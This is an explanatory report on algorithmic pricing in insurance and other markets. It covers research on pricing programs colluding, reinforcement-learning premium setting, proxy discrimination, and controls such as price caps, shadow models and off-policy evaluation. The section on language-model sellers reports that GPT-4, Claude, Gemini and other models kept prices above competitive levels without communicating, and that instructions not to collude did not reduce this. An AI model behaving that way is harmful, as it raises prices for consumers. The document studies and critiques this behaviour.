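This audit covers one algorithm in one simulated market, and other researchers still favour the punishment theory. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes preventing collusion by detecting and dismantling the punishments that Q-learning programs have learned. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) found a pattern of punishment and reward when the two sellers updated their prices at the same time, but in one version of its model the pattern disappeared when they updated at different times.

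### High prices without threats

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that Q-learning sellers can lock in a high price without any punishment. Their proof holds even if every estimate starts at zero, which means the programs have no initial preference for any price.

The two travel insurers illustrate this. Suppose each can charge $140, $145 or $160, and both charged $140 last month. All estimates are zero, so each program picks at random. If both pick $160 two months in a row, each has a positive estimate for charging $160 after a month in which both charged $160. The estimates for $140 and $145 in that situation are still zero. If experimentation ends here, both insurers charge $160 from then on, and neither finds out that $145 would have earned it more. The chance that both programs pick $160 in both months is (1/3)⁴, or 1 in 81.

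With more prices, this route becomes much less likely. For two sellers with 15 prices each, the minimum probability the proof guarantees is at most 1 in 50,625. The true probability could be far higher, because the proof counts only one of the many ways to reach a lasting high price. The proof also applies equally to the competitive price. The two insurers could just as easily have picked $140 twice and stayed there, so even someone who knew the whole learning rule could not predict which price would result.

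Prices may rise above competitive levels even without reinforcement learning. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, study a simpler method, in which each seller uses its past prices and sales to estimate how demand responds to its price, then charges the price that would be most profitable under that estimate. The sellers mistakenly leave their rivals' prices out of the estimate.

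In the travel insurance example, raising the price by $1 costs an insurer two sales if its rival's price stays the same. If the rival's price rises by $1 as well, it costs only one. An insurer whose past prices happened to move in step with its rival's would therefore estimate its sales as

220 − own price

and the most profitable price under this formula is $160, the monopoly price. The insurer has done its arithmetic correctly, but it believes customers are less sensitive to its price than they are.

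Baek and colleagues show that sellers' prices can start to move together even if the sellers at first vary them independently. High prices result when the sellers' average starting prices are similar and on the same side of the competitive price. In an idealised case with equal starting averages, very little initial variation and unlimited time, two insurers that started around $150 would stay there, while two that started around $130 would end up at $160. High prices also appeared, often quickly, when the researchers simulated the rental market of Greater Boston using demand estimated from real data.

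### Reasons for doubt

Many of these results depend on how the programs experiment and when they update their estimates. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites work by Abada and others in which Q-learning sellers that experimented enough did not collude. Asker and others found that prices became competitive when programs also calculated what the prices they had not charged would have earned, and updated their estimates for those prices. Lock-in depends on the programs lacking this information. For programs without memory, *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) concludes that high prices can last for a while but must eventually end.

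The sellers in most experiments are also unusually alike. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, point out that earlier studies varied the learning settings but gave every seller the same ones. When they let the settings differ between sellers, it became difficult for all the sellers to make profits above the competitive level. They could restore such outcomes with a more complex program that also modelled its rivals' behaviour. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of available prices from 15 to 200, their price index also fell, from 0.64 to 0.23, which is still above the competitive level.

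Slow learning is another problem. If sellers changed their prices every hour, 850,000 periods would take 97 years. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) reduced this to about 50,000 periods, or nearly six years of hourly prices, by using an actor-critic method that generalises from each result to nearby prices. In 36% of his simulations, the programs learned punishments that made a one-period undercut unprofitable. He tested only one-period undercuts, so a longer plan might still have been profitable, as it was in the audit.

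Q-learning programs that quickly learned to raise prices would still matter little if companies used other software, and Bichler and colleagues find little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing. The method that Baek and colleagues studied is closer to common practice and can raise prices without long training.

### Evidence from German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017, according to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023). Stephanie Assad and others compared stations before and after they appeared to adopt it. As Bichler and colleagues report, margins rose by 28% where two stations competed and both adopted the software, and did not change at stations without a local competitor. When only one of the two competitors adopted it, margins did not change significantly.

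This pattern is hard to explain by better software alone. If the programs had only become better at estimating what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. The rise was also gradual, over a couple of years, which would fit programs slowly learning not to undercut each other. Frick notes that people who collude without software have taken about as long.

Assad and others could not inspect the programs. Grondin and colleagues warn that stations may have introduced better conventional pricing models at the same time as learning ones, and the data cannot separate their effects. The study by Assad and others is good evidence that competing stations' software raised margins together, but it does not show whether the programs did so through punishment, a lock-in or a mistaken estimate of demand.

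None of these studies concerns insurance, and their results may not apply to it. Calvano and colleagues gave their sellers a fixed cost per unit, whereas an insurer's costs depend on which customers accept its price. Insurance prices may also change less often. An insurer that revised its prices once a day would take 137 years to complete Frick's 50,000 periods. The mistake in demand estimation is a more realistic concern. An insurer could easily make it by studying how many customers left after past price rises without a record of what its rivals charged at the time.

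### Sellers run by language models

A language model is already trained when it starts setting prices, so it can reach high prices much sooner than an algorithm that learns from scratch. In 2024 Fish and others let GPT-4 set prices in the market designed by Calvano and colleagues and told it to maximise long-run profit. Two copies of the model quickly reached prices above the competitive level without communicating. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went, and concern about price wars often appeared in the models' written plans.

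In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested what happens when sellers use different models. The market had four sellers, which used the cheapest versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek with as little reasoning as possible. Each model was given the prices from the last 20 periods, along with its own sales, profits and short notes. The instructions did not mention coordination or undercutting. Lee tested 11 combinations of models, running each 20 times for 200 periods.

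When all four sellers used the same model, the profit gain was 79% for Claude, 72% for Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. GPT had no gain because its prices drifted above even the monopoly level, where so many customers stopped buying that profits fell. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep a market from settling.

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. Profit gains were higher than the models' separate results would suggest in markets that included Gemini, which started with the highest prices, and lower in markets that included Claude. Gemini earned less than Claude and DeepSeek in mixed markets because they charged a few cents less. Gemini did the most to keep prices up, but once a market had settled, it cut its own price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five.

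Lee's results come from small models, and stronger ones may behave differently. But they show that an insurer could not predict market prices from its own program alone, because changing a rival's model can change what everybody charges. Telling a model not to collude may not help much. Lee cites a 2026 study by Bracale Syrnikov and others of pairs of sellers, in which such an instruction did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did.

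### Why coordination without an agreement is generally lawful

Competition law mainly targets agreements between companies. According to Chica and colleagues, collusion under US law requires an agreement, so sellers who keep prices high without one generally act lawfully, as do companies whose pricing programs never communicate. Economists call such behaviour tacit collusion, and Bichler and colleagues describe it as legal in most jurisdictions. A petrol station that raises its price after seeing a higher one across the road is deciding independently, using public information. Stations also react to each other's prices when they compete, so banning such reactions would prohibit much ordinary competition.

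Price-fixing agreements are illegal even when software carries them out. In *United States v. Topkins*, poster sellers on Amazon agreed on prices and then wrote code to implement the agreement. In *United States v. RealPage*, the Department of Justice alleged that landlords had coordinated rents through software that pooled their confidential data. Grondin and colleagues cite a 2024 brief in which the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, said that competitors may also break existing rules by using the same pretrained algorithm or agreeing on its settings.

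The legal scholar and economist Joseph Harrington has proposed identifying collusion by sellers' strategies of punishment and reward, not by high prices alone. The dispute over the Calvano experiment matters for this proposal because, if programs can lock in high prices without threats or raise them through faulty demand estimates, a regulator who looks only for punishment will miss both. Chica and colleagues mention an alternative by Hartline and others, a statistical audit that uses the data a pricing program collects to check whether its behaviour is plausibly non-collusive.

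## Learning systems that set insurance premiums

### What insurers use today

Premiums that update automatically while an insurer is selling policies appear to be rare, although the evidence is indirect. The 2019 Dutch study described earlier suggests this, but more recent surveys mostly record only whether an insurer uses AI.

EIOPA, the EU's supervisory authority for insurance and pensions, surveyed insurers in 2023 (EIOPA, 2024). According to its *Report on the Digitalisation of the European Insurance Sector* (2024), half of the non-life insurers and 24% of the life insurers that responded used AI. Another 30% of the non-life insurers and 39% of the life insurers expected to start within three years.

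These percentages cover claims handling, fraud detection and sales as well as pricing, so an insurer that uses AI only to check repair invoices counts the same as one that sets premiums with a neural network. EIOPA's *Impact Assessment of Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) adds that insurers mostly reported using simpler, more explainable algorithms, usually with human oversight. Nearly two-thirds of the 347 insurers in a later EIOPA survey (2026) used generative AI, but an insurer can use it to answer customers' letters and still calculate every premium with a GLM.

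Günther and colleagues note that generalised linear models and related statistical methods still dominate actuarial research on pricing. According to *AI, insurance, discrimination and unfair differentiation* (van Bekkum, Zuiderveen Borgesius and Heskes, 2024), British insurers increasingly use machine learning to assess risks, while Dutch insurers seem more cautious.

*Insurance pricing on price comparison websites via reinforcement learning* describes the standard way British insurers set quotes on these sites. The insurer trains supervised models on past data and feeds their predictions into software that chooses each quote. Insurers often make several targeted price changes in a single week, so a customer who gets different quotes on Monday and Thursday can't conclude that a program has learned something in between.

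Many insurers buy AI components from other companies, but suppliers' claims are weak evidence too, given how loosely people use the word "self-learning".

Researchers have gone further than most insurers in using learning systems to set prices. In 2019 Krasheninnikova and others used Q-learning to set renewal prices that would keep customers while maximising revenue. Palmborg and Lindskog point out that this work left out the cost of claims, so a program could earn a high reward by renewing customers at a loss. Their study includes claims and follows the finances of a whole insurer.

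### One premium for a whole insurer

Palmborg and Lindskog studied a mutual insurer, which is owned by its customers and has no shareholders expecting dividends. They gave it three aims: low premiums, little change in premiums from year to year, and a small risk of default. These aims conflict, because low premiums leave less money for a bad year, and a sudden increase after a bad year makes premiums unstable.

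The insurer has to set a premium before it knows what claims will cost, and it pays some claims years after the accident. The premium also affects how many customers the insurer has the next year. In the study, the program sets one premium a year for everybody, so it cannot charge one driver more than another.

The researchers began with a model small enough to solve exactly. The insurer has ten customers who never leave, and its expected costs are 70 a year, or 7 per customer, in arbitrary units. The state consists of last year's premium and the surplus, which is what the insurer has left after setting money aside for claims. Last year's premium matters because customers sign up throughout the year, so half of what they pay covers the following year. With 171 possible surpluses and 100 possible premiums, there are 17,100 states.

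The researchers knew the probability of every possible next state in this model, so they could use policy iteration. The computer starts with any premium rule and calculates the value of each state under it. It then uses those values to choose the best premium in each state, and repeats both steps until the rule stops changing. The final rule is optimal, so the researchers could check a learned rule against it.

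In the next version of the problem, the number of customers varies, with an average of 18 × P^(−0.3) signing up at a premium of P. About ten sign up at a premium of 7, and about a fifth fewer at 14. The state now also includes the number of contracts in each of the last two years, which raises the number of states to about 100 million, too many for policy iteration or tables of estimates to be practical.

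A third model has about 200,000 customers. Its claims pattern is based on real motor liability data, with payments spread over ten years. Its state is described by 13 numbers, several of which can take any value in a range, so no table could list all the states.

The researchers used SARSA with function approximation for all three models. Their formula adds up cosine waves of different frequencies, each with its own weight. In the ten-customer model, 64 weights replaced a table of 1.71 million entries. In the model with varying customer numbers, the most flexible version of the formula needed 1,024 weights. The same method would have needed about 268 million for the motor model, so the researchers simplified how the claims history affects the estimate, which reduced the number to 1,033.

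### The penalty for default

A single reward had to cover all three aims. The program loses points each year according to the premium it charges:

cost(p) = p + 1.2^p − 1

A higher premium always brings a larger penalty, and each further increase adds more to the penalty than the one before. Charging 7 every year gives a penalty of 9.58 points a year, while alternating between 4 and 10 gives an average of 10.13, although the average premium is the same. The formula therefore favours low, steady premiums.

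These points are not money, and without a further rule the program could lose the fewest by charging almost nothing until the insurer failed. Palmborg and Lindskog therefore end the run when the surplus falls below −20 and impose a penalty:

cost of default = (1 + η) × cost(20)

The highest premium available is 20, with a cost of 57.34 points, and η (eta) sets the size of the penalty. The discount factor is 0.9, so charging 20 forever would cost 57.34 / (1 − 0.9), or about 573 points. Default costs more than that whenever η is above 9. The researchers set η to 10, which makes default cost about 631 points.

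If η were 2, the program would lose only 172 points for a default. It loses 197 points for charging the highest premium for four years, so if the insurer were in serious trouble, the program could score better by letting it fail than by keeping premiums at that level for four years to save it. A higher η should make the program raise premiums earlier and keep a larger surplus. Palmborg and Lindskog ran the study only with η at 10, so these effects are inferred from the formula, not from an experiment.

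The point at which the run ends also affects the reward. An insurer that can owe 20 before it fails has more room to recover than one that fails at zero, so the best premium rule is different. The researchers also considered forbidding any premium that would make the expected surplus negative, but the insurer would then have to predict how many customers each premium would attract, which is hard.

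Nobody could work out the right settings from the insurer's accounts. Palmborg and Lindskog write that designing the reward may take trial and error, because it is not clear beforehand what premium rule a given cost formula will produce. They chose 1.2 partly for technical reasons. An earlier researcher had used 1.5, which would have raised the penalty for the highest premium from 57 points to 3,344, and such extreme rewards can cause numerical problems for SARSA with this kind of formula.

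### How the learned rule performed

In October 2022, before the study's publication, Palmborg and Lindskog presented average scores from simulations. The program can only lose points, so all scores are negative and a score closer to zero is better.

| Premium rule | Ten fixed customers | Varying number of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution for ten fixed customers | −85.91 | −116.70 |
| SARSA, most flexible formula | −86.11 | −97.17 |
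| SARSA, least flexible formula | −86.59 | −128.83 |
| One-year rule with a minimum premium of 6.4 | −93.58 | −100.92 |
| Best constant premium | −122.70 | −131.85 |

The one-year rule sets the lowest premium that should keep the surplus from going negative in the coming year, with a minimum of 6.4. When the minimum was 0.2 and customer numbers varied, the rule scored −360.69.

With ten fixed customers, the most flexible learned rule came within 0.2 points of the best possible score. Q-learning with a table scored slightly worse, at −86.50, after about 30 times as many simulated runs. When customer numbers varied, the learned rule beat the one-year rule by less than four points, but the one-year rule had the advantage of using the exact relationship between price and demand.

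The exact solution was the best possible rule for ten fixed customers, but it scored worse than the simple one-year rule once customers could come and go. In one test, the insurer started with a surplus of 100 and only five customers. The exact solution set the first-year premium much too low, and the insurer defaulted in 10 of 300 runs, compared with none under the learned rule. A low premium is dangerous here because it attracts customers. At a premium of 0.2, about 29 would sign up, each costing the insurer around 6 in claims and expenses.

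The insurer could still default when it used the learned rule. From a bad start, with a surplus of −10 and 20 customers in each of the previous two years, it defaulted in 91 of 300 runs with the learned rule and in 213 with the exact solution.

*Supplement to Premium Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Palmborg and Lindskog, 2022) compares the learned rule for the motor model with an interval rule, which charges roughly the expected cost per customer while the surplus stays within a target range and adjusts the premium when it leaves that range. From a bad start, the insurer defaulted in 6 of 300 runs under the learned rule, 67 under the interval rule and 257 under the best constant premium. But the interval rule tended to charge less on average. An insurer less worried about default could reasonably prefer it, even though the learned rule scored better on the chosen reward.

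Palmborg and Lindskog also describe several ways the learning can go wrong. If the step size is too large, the weights can grow without limit, and the researchers first looked for a safe value by trial and error. If the formula is too simple, as in the table's third row, the learned rule can be worse than one that a person could state in a sentence.

When the system explored with an epsilon-greedy policy, it learned a rule that generally charged more than the best rule and scored −92.74 with ten fixed customers, compared with −86.11 when it explored with softmax. This may be the same effect as in the cliff example, with default in place of the cliff. The known convergence proofs did not fully cover the softmax version either, so the researchers relied on its results in simulation.

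All this learning happens before the insurer charges anyone, so the insurer could freeze the rule before using it. Palmborg and Lindskog say their method could be extended to account for differences between customers, but that there would then be many more premiums to choose from and the rule itself might need function approximation.

### Quotes for price comparison websites

The program in *Insurance pricing on price comparison websites via reinforcement learning* sets a separate price for each new customer. Two of the researchers worked for the British insurer esure, which also provided the commercial data on which they modelled their synthetic customers.

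Its main difficulty is that customers accept fewer than 2% of quotes. If the program counted only actual sales, at least 980 of every 1,000 quotes would bring no reward, and it would learn very slowly. The researchers therefore used another model to estimate how likely a customer is to accept each price, and rewarded the program for the expected profit:

reward = estimated chance of acceptance × (price − expected cost)

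Suppose a customer's expected cost is $400. The five cheapest rivals charge an average of $500 and the next five an average of $540. Under the demand formula in the study, a quote of $480 has a 2.4% chance of acceptance, which makes the reward $1.94. At $450 the chance is 5.8% and the reward $2.88. At $420 the chance rises to 8.8%, but the reward falls to $1.75 because the expected profit on a sale is only $20. The program never sees the rivals' prices when it quotes, so it has to learn from the customer's details which price is likely to earn the highest reward.

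The reward covers only the first year. The researchers left out profit from renewals because it is less certain, and they argue that this makes the program more cautious. But like the first-year reward in the earlier table of four policies, the reward gives the program no incentive to keep customers.

The researchers started with 35,000 synthetic customers, described by 16 features such as age and credit risk, and kept 7,000 for testing. From the rest they drew five million examples with replacement. They then trained an actor-critic program offline on simulated customers drawn from these data. The program chose among about 600 adjustments to a standard premium, of up to 30% in either direction.

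The researchers did not let the learning program start on real customers, and they warn that a learner could set disastrous prices in its early stages. In their test, a program that chose price adjustments at random lost money very quickly.

After launch, the insurer would update the pricing rule as new market data came in. Information about rivals' prices usually arrives weeks after a quote, so the updates would lag behind the market. In the experiments, each program was trained first and then tested on other synthetic customers, so the results do not show how well the updating works. The paper reports no use with real customers.

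In the test, the program earned more than five of the six alternatives. The one that did better knew the rivals' prices and the true demand formula. Three of the others estimated rivals' prices, but the researchers gave those estimates random errors of typically 30%, and made two of the three sets of estimates consistently 20% too high or too low as well. An insurer with better estimates might not gain as much by switching to the program.

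The reward also depends on a model that may be wrong. If the acceptance model overestimates how many customers will accept a price, the program earns a high reward for quoting it even though few customers buy. Günther and colleagues describe this as a common problem when an insurer first estimates demand and then looks for the most profitable price. Errors in the estimate can lead to consistently poor prices and an inflated revenue forecast.

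### Avoiding a price after bad luck

A program that learns from actual claims can give up a perfectly good price because one customer had an accident. The earlier renewal example used an $8,500 accident, but a much smaller one is enough. If the insurer loses $2,000 in a year on a driver who pays $500, and the program values the next state at $30, its estimate for a $500 premium falls from $41.20 to

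41.20 + 0.1 × (−2,000 + 0.9 × 30 − 41.20) = −160.22

The program now chooses $520, which it estimates is worth $41. The accident had nothing to do with the $20 difference in price. If the same driver had been charged $520, that estimate would have fallen to about −$158, and similar drivers would have kept paying $500. Their premium therefore depends on which price the driver who had the accident happened to be charged.

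As with the larger accident, only experiments can now correct the estimate. If each experiment produced the earlier target of $52, the epsilon-greedy policy with 20 premiums would need about 5,500 quotes to bring the estimate back above $41. A softmax policy at a temperature of 1 would choose $500 less than once in 10⁸⁷ quotes, so in practice never.

An actuary who looks only at current prices would see a $20 increase but no recent losses at $500, because the program has stopped selling at that price. Finding the cause would require records that go back to the accident.

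Palmborg and Lindskog found a related problem when they ran Q-learning on the ten-customer model. Some states came up so rarely that the program had not found the best premium for them even after very many runs. One example is a negative surplus straight after a very high premium, which usually requires extreme claims. An insurer in that position would need good advice about its next premium, but the program has had little chance to learn which premium to recommend.

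The program starts with every estimate set to zero to encourage early experiments. Since every result in the model is negative, an untried premium looks better than any the program has tried. This makes the program test every premium at least a few times, but it does not make it retry a premium whose estimate has already fallen after a bad result.

The price comparison program avoids this kind of bad luck by using expected costs in its reward, but as a result, real losses don't correct its prices. If the insurer's cost model underestimates costs by $50 for some group of drivers, the program will keep quoting them prices that are too low until somebody corrects the model.

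### Different prices for the same risk

Exploration can give two customers different premiums even if the insurer knows of no difference between them. The price comparison program learns a probability for each price adjustment. According to *Insurance pricing on price comparison websites via reinforcement learning*, the insurer can either use these probabilities to draw a price at random or always quote the most probable price. If it draws at random, two customers with the same standard premium of $500 could in the extreme case get quotes of $350 and $650. If it always quotes the most probable price, identical customers get identical quotes until the next update.

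The limited test period that Günther and colleagues propose would create such differences deliberately, and they would be noticeable even if the test prices were close together. If the insurer picks each customer's price at random from $475, $500 and $525, two identical customers pay different prices two times out of three, and the average difference across all pairs is about $22.

One argument for such a test is that it gives every customer the same chance of a low price and may show the insurer that it can profitably charge less. But a customer who pays $525 while her neighbour pays $475 gets no benefit from having had an equal chance. If the insurer bases next year's premium on this year's, she may also keep paying more after the test ends. The insurer cannot justify the extra $50 by her risk, because her risk played no part in setting it.

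Experiments in a simulator avoid these differences because no real customer pays the experimental prices. Palmborg and Lindskog's program could try very high and very low premiums for thousands of simulated years without harming anybody. But what it learned depended on how well the researchers had modelled customers and claims, as the failure of the exact solution showed.

Real experiments give an insurer direct evidence of how customers react to a higher price, which a simulator cannot provide. The program can also learn from that evidence which customers will tolerate a higher price.

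### Learning willingness to pay instead of risk

A program that seeks profit can charge more for a trait that has no connection with claims. Suppose two groups of drivers each cost an insurer $400 a year. Among those who compare prices, 90% renew at $500 but only 60% at $540. Among those who rarely compare, 92% renew at $500 and 90% at $540. The expected profit per driver is then:

| Group | Profit at $500 | Profit at $540 |
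|---|---|---|
| Often compare prices | $90 | $84 |
| Rarely compare prices | $92 | $126 |

The program will charge the first group $500 and the second $540, 8% more, as in the March case. It can do this without a loyalty variable if age and claims history help it predict who will renew.

EIOPA says that pricing based on customers' willingness to pay or their tendency to shop around can raise significant concerns about consumer protection. Insurers could price this way before they had learning programs, as Allstate's plan in Maryland showed. Allstate designed its plan to do this, but a learning program rewarded for profit can arrive at such prices without anyone asking for them.

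The demand formula from the price comparison study leads to a similar result for new customers. In the earlier example, with an expected cost of $400 and rivals at $500 and $540, the most profitable quote is about $452. If rivals charge another customer $100 more, at $600 and $640, the most profitable quote for her is about $509, although her expected cost is also $400. A program that learns to predict such differences from customers' details will charge some of them more because other companies do. If those companies overcharge people in certain neighbourhoods, the program can learn to do the same without any data on why they do it.

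### Proxies for a protected trait

Deleting a protected trait from the data does not prevent a program from learning its effects. Suppose an insurer's records show average claims of $600 for one ethnic group and $500 for another. The insurer removes ethnicity but keeps the postal area. In the northern area, 80% of drivers belong to the group with higher claims, compared with 20% in the southern area. The average claims cost is therefore $580 in the north and $520 in the south.

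A model trained on these records charges drivers in the north $60 more, even though living there does not itself cause claims. Drivers from the group with higher average claims now pay $568 on average and the others pay $532, so $36 of the original $100 difference remains. The model also overcharges northern drivers from the group with lower average claims, who pay $80 more than their group's average claims.

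More data can make the substitute more accurate. If the program's two classes of drivers matched the groups 95% of the time instead of 80%, $81 of the difference would remain. Van Bekkum and colleagues note that machine learning may find new signs of risk that the insurer did not choose in advance, and they list web searches, shopping habits and selfies among the data that insurers could analyse. Dutch insurers expected to use bank account data but were not yet convinced that social media data were worth using.

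In this example the groups do differ in average claims, so a more accurate model would make the problem worse. In other cases the records are biased. For example, if an insurer investigated one group's claims more strictly and rejected more of them, its records would understate what that group would have cost under equal treatment. EIOPA warns that the complexity of some AI systems increases the risk of biased results, because they can pick up complicated correlations in the training data.

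A protected trait can also affect the premium through willingness to pay. If older people or people with certain disabilities find it harder to compare prices online, a program rewarded for profit will learn to charge them more, even if their claims are no higher than anyone else's. An insurer that checked only its cost model for unfairness to these groups would miss the extra charge, because it comes from the model that predicts who will accept the price.

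## How far limits and tests make decisions predictable

An insurer can decide when its pricing program may change, which prices it may quote and what evidence a new version needs before release. These controls make some of the program's decisions easier to predict, but they usually slow its learning or reduce profit.

### Freezing the program between reviews

If an insurer freezes its pricing program in January and reviews it in July, nobody has to predict what the program will learn in between. Unless the program uses random draws, a driver's price can change only when the driver's details change or the insurer releases a new version, which staff can first check on the customer list.

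The remaining surprises tend to come with the new version. As Brauer, Menzel and Wüthrich (2025) explain in *Model Monitoring*, refitting a whole pricing model often shifts the contributions of the rating factors, because the factors are correlated. Suppose the old version multiplies a $500 base by 1.30 for drivers under 25 and by 1.10 for drivers with a new licence, and the new version swaps these two multipliers. A young driver with a new licence pays $715 under both versions, but the price for a 45-year-old with a new licence rises from $550 to $650. The records contain so few 45-year-old beginners that both versions fit almost equally well.

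Customers dislike such jumps. *Believing the Bot* (Richman, von Rummell and Wüthrich, 2019) says that policyholders expect a fairly constant price unless something serious happens or their risk changes. Actuaries have long valued stable models for this reason, but most machine-learning methods don't aim for stability.

Freezing also lets the model go out of date. If repair costs rise by 1% a month, after a year claims will cost almost 13% more than the model predicts. Brauer and colleagues note that insurers often update their models on a fixed schedule, such as every one or two years. A fixed schedule can be too slow when the market changes, and can lead to unnecessary work when the market is stable.

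### Limits on prices

A cap on yearly price changes works even if the program keeps learning and nobody understands its parameters. With a cap of 5%, a driver who pays $500 this year will pay between $475 and $525 next year. This cap would have prevented the 8% rise in March from happening in one step.

The cap makes it possible to predict the range a premium will fall within, but not the exact amount, and the range widens every year. A $500 premium could reach $638 after five annual rises of 5%. A program that maximises profit over several years might also learn to charge new customers more from the start, because the cap limits later increases.

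A floor at the risk premium stops the program from selling below expected cost to win customers, but the floor is only as accurate as the insurer's cost model. It can also conflict with the cap. If a driver who pays $500 has two accidents and her risk premium rises to $560, the cap allows at most $525 but the floor requires at least $560. The insurer has to decide in advance which limit takes precedence.

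Limits can also rule out good prices, and the insurer may never find out, because the program can't test a price it isn't allowed to quote.

Günther and colleagues put a floor in the price formula of their simulated travel insurer. Their pricing rules can change only the profit loading, which is normally 5% of expected cost, and the test policy changes it by at most a fifth in either direction. A customer with an expected cost of $100 therefore pays between $104 and $106. This range makes the price predictable enough for most purposes, even if nobody can explain the exact amount.

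### Running a new version in parallel

In parallel running, the existing version sets the price while the new one calculates its own price for the same customer, and the insurer stores both prices. Engineers often call the new version a shadow model. It is tested on real customers' data, including strange or incomplete records, but nobody pays its prices. If a developer has mixed up two columns in the customer file, the resulting odd prices may show up on the first day.

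*ChequeMark* (2026), a proposal for detecting fraudulent bank deposits, includes a register that would label every model version as shadow, production or retired. Running a shadow version in parallel suits fraud detection because a deposit is fraudulent or honest whatever score the shadow version gives it, so the bank can often check the score later. But in insurance pricing, the outcome depends on the quote. If the production version quotes $500 and the customer accepts, the insurer doesn't learn whether she would have accepted the shadow version's $540.

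Parallel running therefore shows what the new version would charge but not how customers or rivals would respond. A continual learner tested this way also learns from responses to another program's quotes, so its prices may change once it starts learning from responses to its own. The test requires extra computing and, if the new version is better, the insurer forgoes the additional profit it would have made during the test.

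### Estimating a new policy's profit from old quotes

Off-policy evaluation can fill part of this gap if the old policy sometimes quoted the prices that the new one would choose. The basic method gives more weight to old quotes that the new policy would make more often:

estimated value = (1/n) × Σ Rᵢ × π_new(Aᵢ | Xᵢ) / π_old(Aᵢ | Xᵢ)

Here n is the number of quotes, Rᵢ is the profit from quote i, Aᵢ is the price and Xᵢ is the customer's details. The fraction, called the importance weight, is the new policy's probability of quoting that price to that customer divided by the old policy's.

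Suppose the old policy quoted a low price 80% of the time and a high price 20% of the time, and the new one would quote them 30% and 70% of the time. A low quote gets a weight of 0.30 / 0.80 = 0.375 and a high quote gets 0.70 / 0.20 = 3.5. If low quotes earned $10 on average and high quotes $14, counting refusals as zero, then 1,000 old quotes give

(800 × 0.375 × 10 + 200 × 3.5 × 14) / 1,000 = $12.80

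The old policy earned $10.80 per quote, so the new one looks $2 better. But 200 high quotes now determine 70% of the total weight, and a few lucky sales among them could change the answer. A common rule of thumb for how much information remains is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

1,000² / (800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5²) ≈ 390

The 1,000 quotes are therefore about as informative as 390 quotes made under the new policy. If the old policy had quoted the high price only 2% of the time, they would be only as informative as about 41.

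If the old policy never quoted the high price, the data don't show what that price would earn. The formula would still give an estimate of $3, as if high quotes earned nothing, because all 1,000 quotes would be low ones with a weight of 0.3. Günther and colleagues therefore require overlap, meaning that the old policy must have had some chance of making every quote the new one might make. An insurer that has always given each type of customer a single fixed price can't meet this condition without first quoting random test prices for a period.

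Even a good estimate gives only the average profit, not the price a particular driver will get. It also assumes that customers respond as they did when the insurer collected the data, so a rival's price cut can quickly make it wrong. This version of the method treats each quote as a separate decision, and Günther and colleagues leave pricing over a customer's successive renewals to future research.

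### A test on simulated travel insurance

Günther and colleagues compared three estimators in their May 2026 study. The direct method fits a model that predicts profit from the price and the customer's details, then averages its predictions for the prices the new policy would quote. It needs no weights, but if the model is wrong, more data won't correct it. The inverse propensity score (IPS) estimator is the weighting formula above. The researchers' own version, the kernelized IPS estimator, also assumes that profit changes smoothly with price, so it can use results from nearby prices.

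In a small example, there are three identical customers and a normal price of 100. The insurer offers each customer a discount of 10%, 20% or 30%, chosen at random. The customers offered 10% and 30% accept, paying 90 and 70, and the one offered 20% refuses. IPS values the three discounts at 90, 0 and 70, since it has one result for each. The kernelized version fits a straight line through these values and gets about 63, 53 and 43. These estimates are more believable, because the IPS values imply that customers would never accept a 20% discount.

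For the main tests, the researchers simulated people buying travel insurance with an airline ticket. Each customer had a ticket price between 100 and 2,000, a departure date up to a year ahead, and other details such as the number of passengers. Expected claims were a tenth of the ticket price. The old policy changed the loading by −20%, −10%, 0%, 10% or 20%, with equal probability. The researchers hid the destination from the estimators and made price sensitivity depend on combinations of details that the direct method's model could not represent. Because they had programmed the customers' behaviour, they knew what every policy would earn.

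In estimating the value of leaving the loading unchanged for everyone, the kernelized estimator was about as accurate as ordinary IPS with twice as much data. The direct method's error hardly fell once the data covered more than 50,000 customers, because its model was wrong. The kernelized estimator could also estimate the value of untried adjustments. With 100,000 customers, it remained reliable slightly outside the tested range of −20% to 20%, but its errors grew as the adjustments approached 30%.

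The researchers then used three methods to find the most profitable pricing rule, repeating this on 20 samples of a million customers. All three came close to the best possible profit, and a neural network came closest. The conventional method estimates demand first and then picks the price with the highest predicted profit. It overestimated the profit it would make, because the price it picks is often one whose prediction is too high. This happened even when the researchers removed the complicated combinations from the customers' behaviour.

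A milder form of the same problem affects any insurer that compares many candidate rules on the same quotes. Suppose 100 rules are equally good and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of $0.50. On average, the best-looking rule will then appear about $1.25 better than it is. The insurer can correct for this by setting aside some quotes for a final test of the winner.

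The study shows that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold, but real customers may behave differently. In the simulation's formula, a customer can be 80% less likely to buy at $106 than at $105. Günther and colleagues name real insurance portfolios as a next step.

### Records that reproduce a decision

Good records let an insurer reconstruct a price afterwards, even if nobody could have predicted it. The insurer has to save the customer's details, the code and the program's parameters at the time of the quote. If the program draws prices at random, the insurer also has to save the seed and the number of draws made before the quote. *ChequeMark* recommends storing the model version with every prediction.

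The training data, code and seed alone may not reproduce the parameters, so the insurer should save the parameters too. The network with 16,100 multiplications described earlier has about as many weights, which take up roughly 64 kilobytes. Saving a copy after each of a million quotes would take about 64 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. A quote recomputed from its saved copy would then differ from the original only by small rounding differences between computers.

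With such records, an actuary can trace a $20 increase to an accident that happened months earlier. Off-policy evaluation also requires them, because its weights depend on the probability of each old quote. The main drawback is that the insurer has to store and protect detailed personal data for years. And if the program keeps learning, the records don't help to predict its next price.

### Monitoring for drift and switching off

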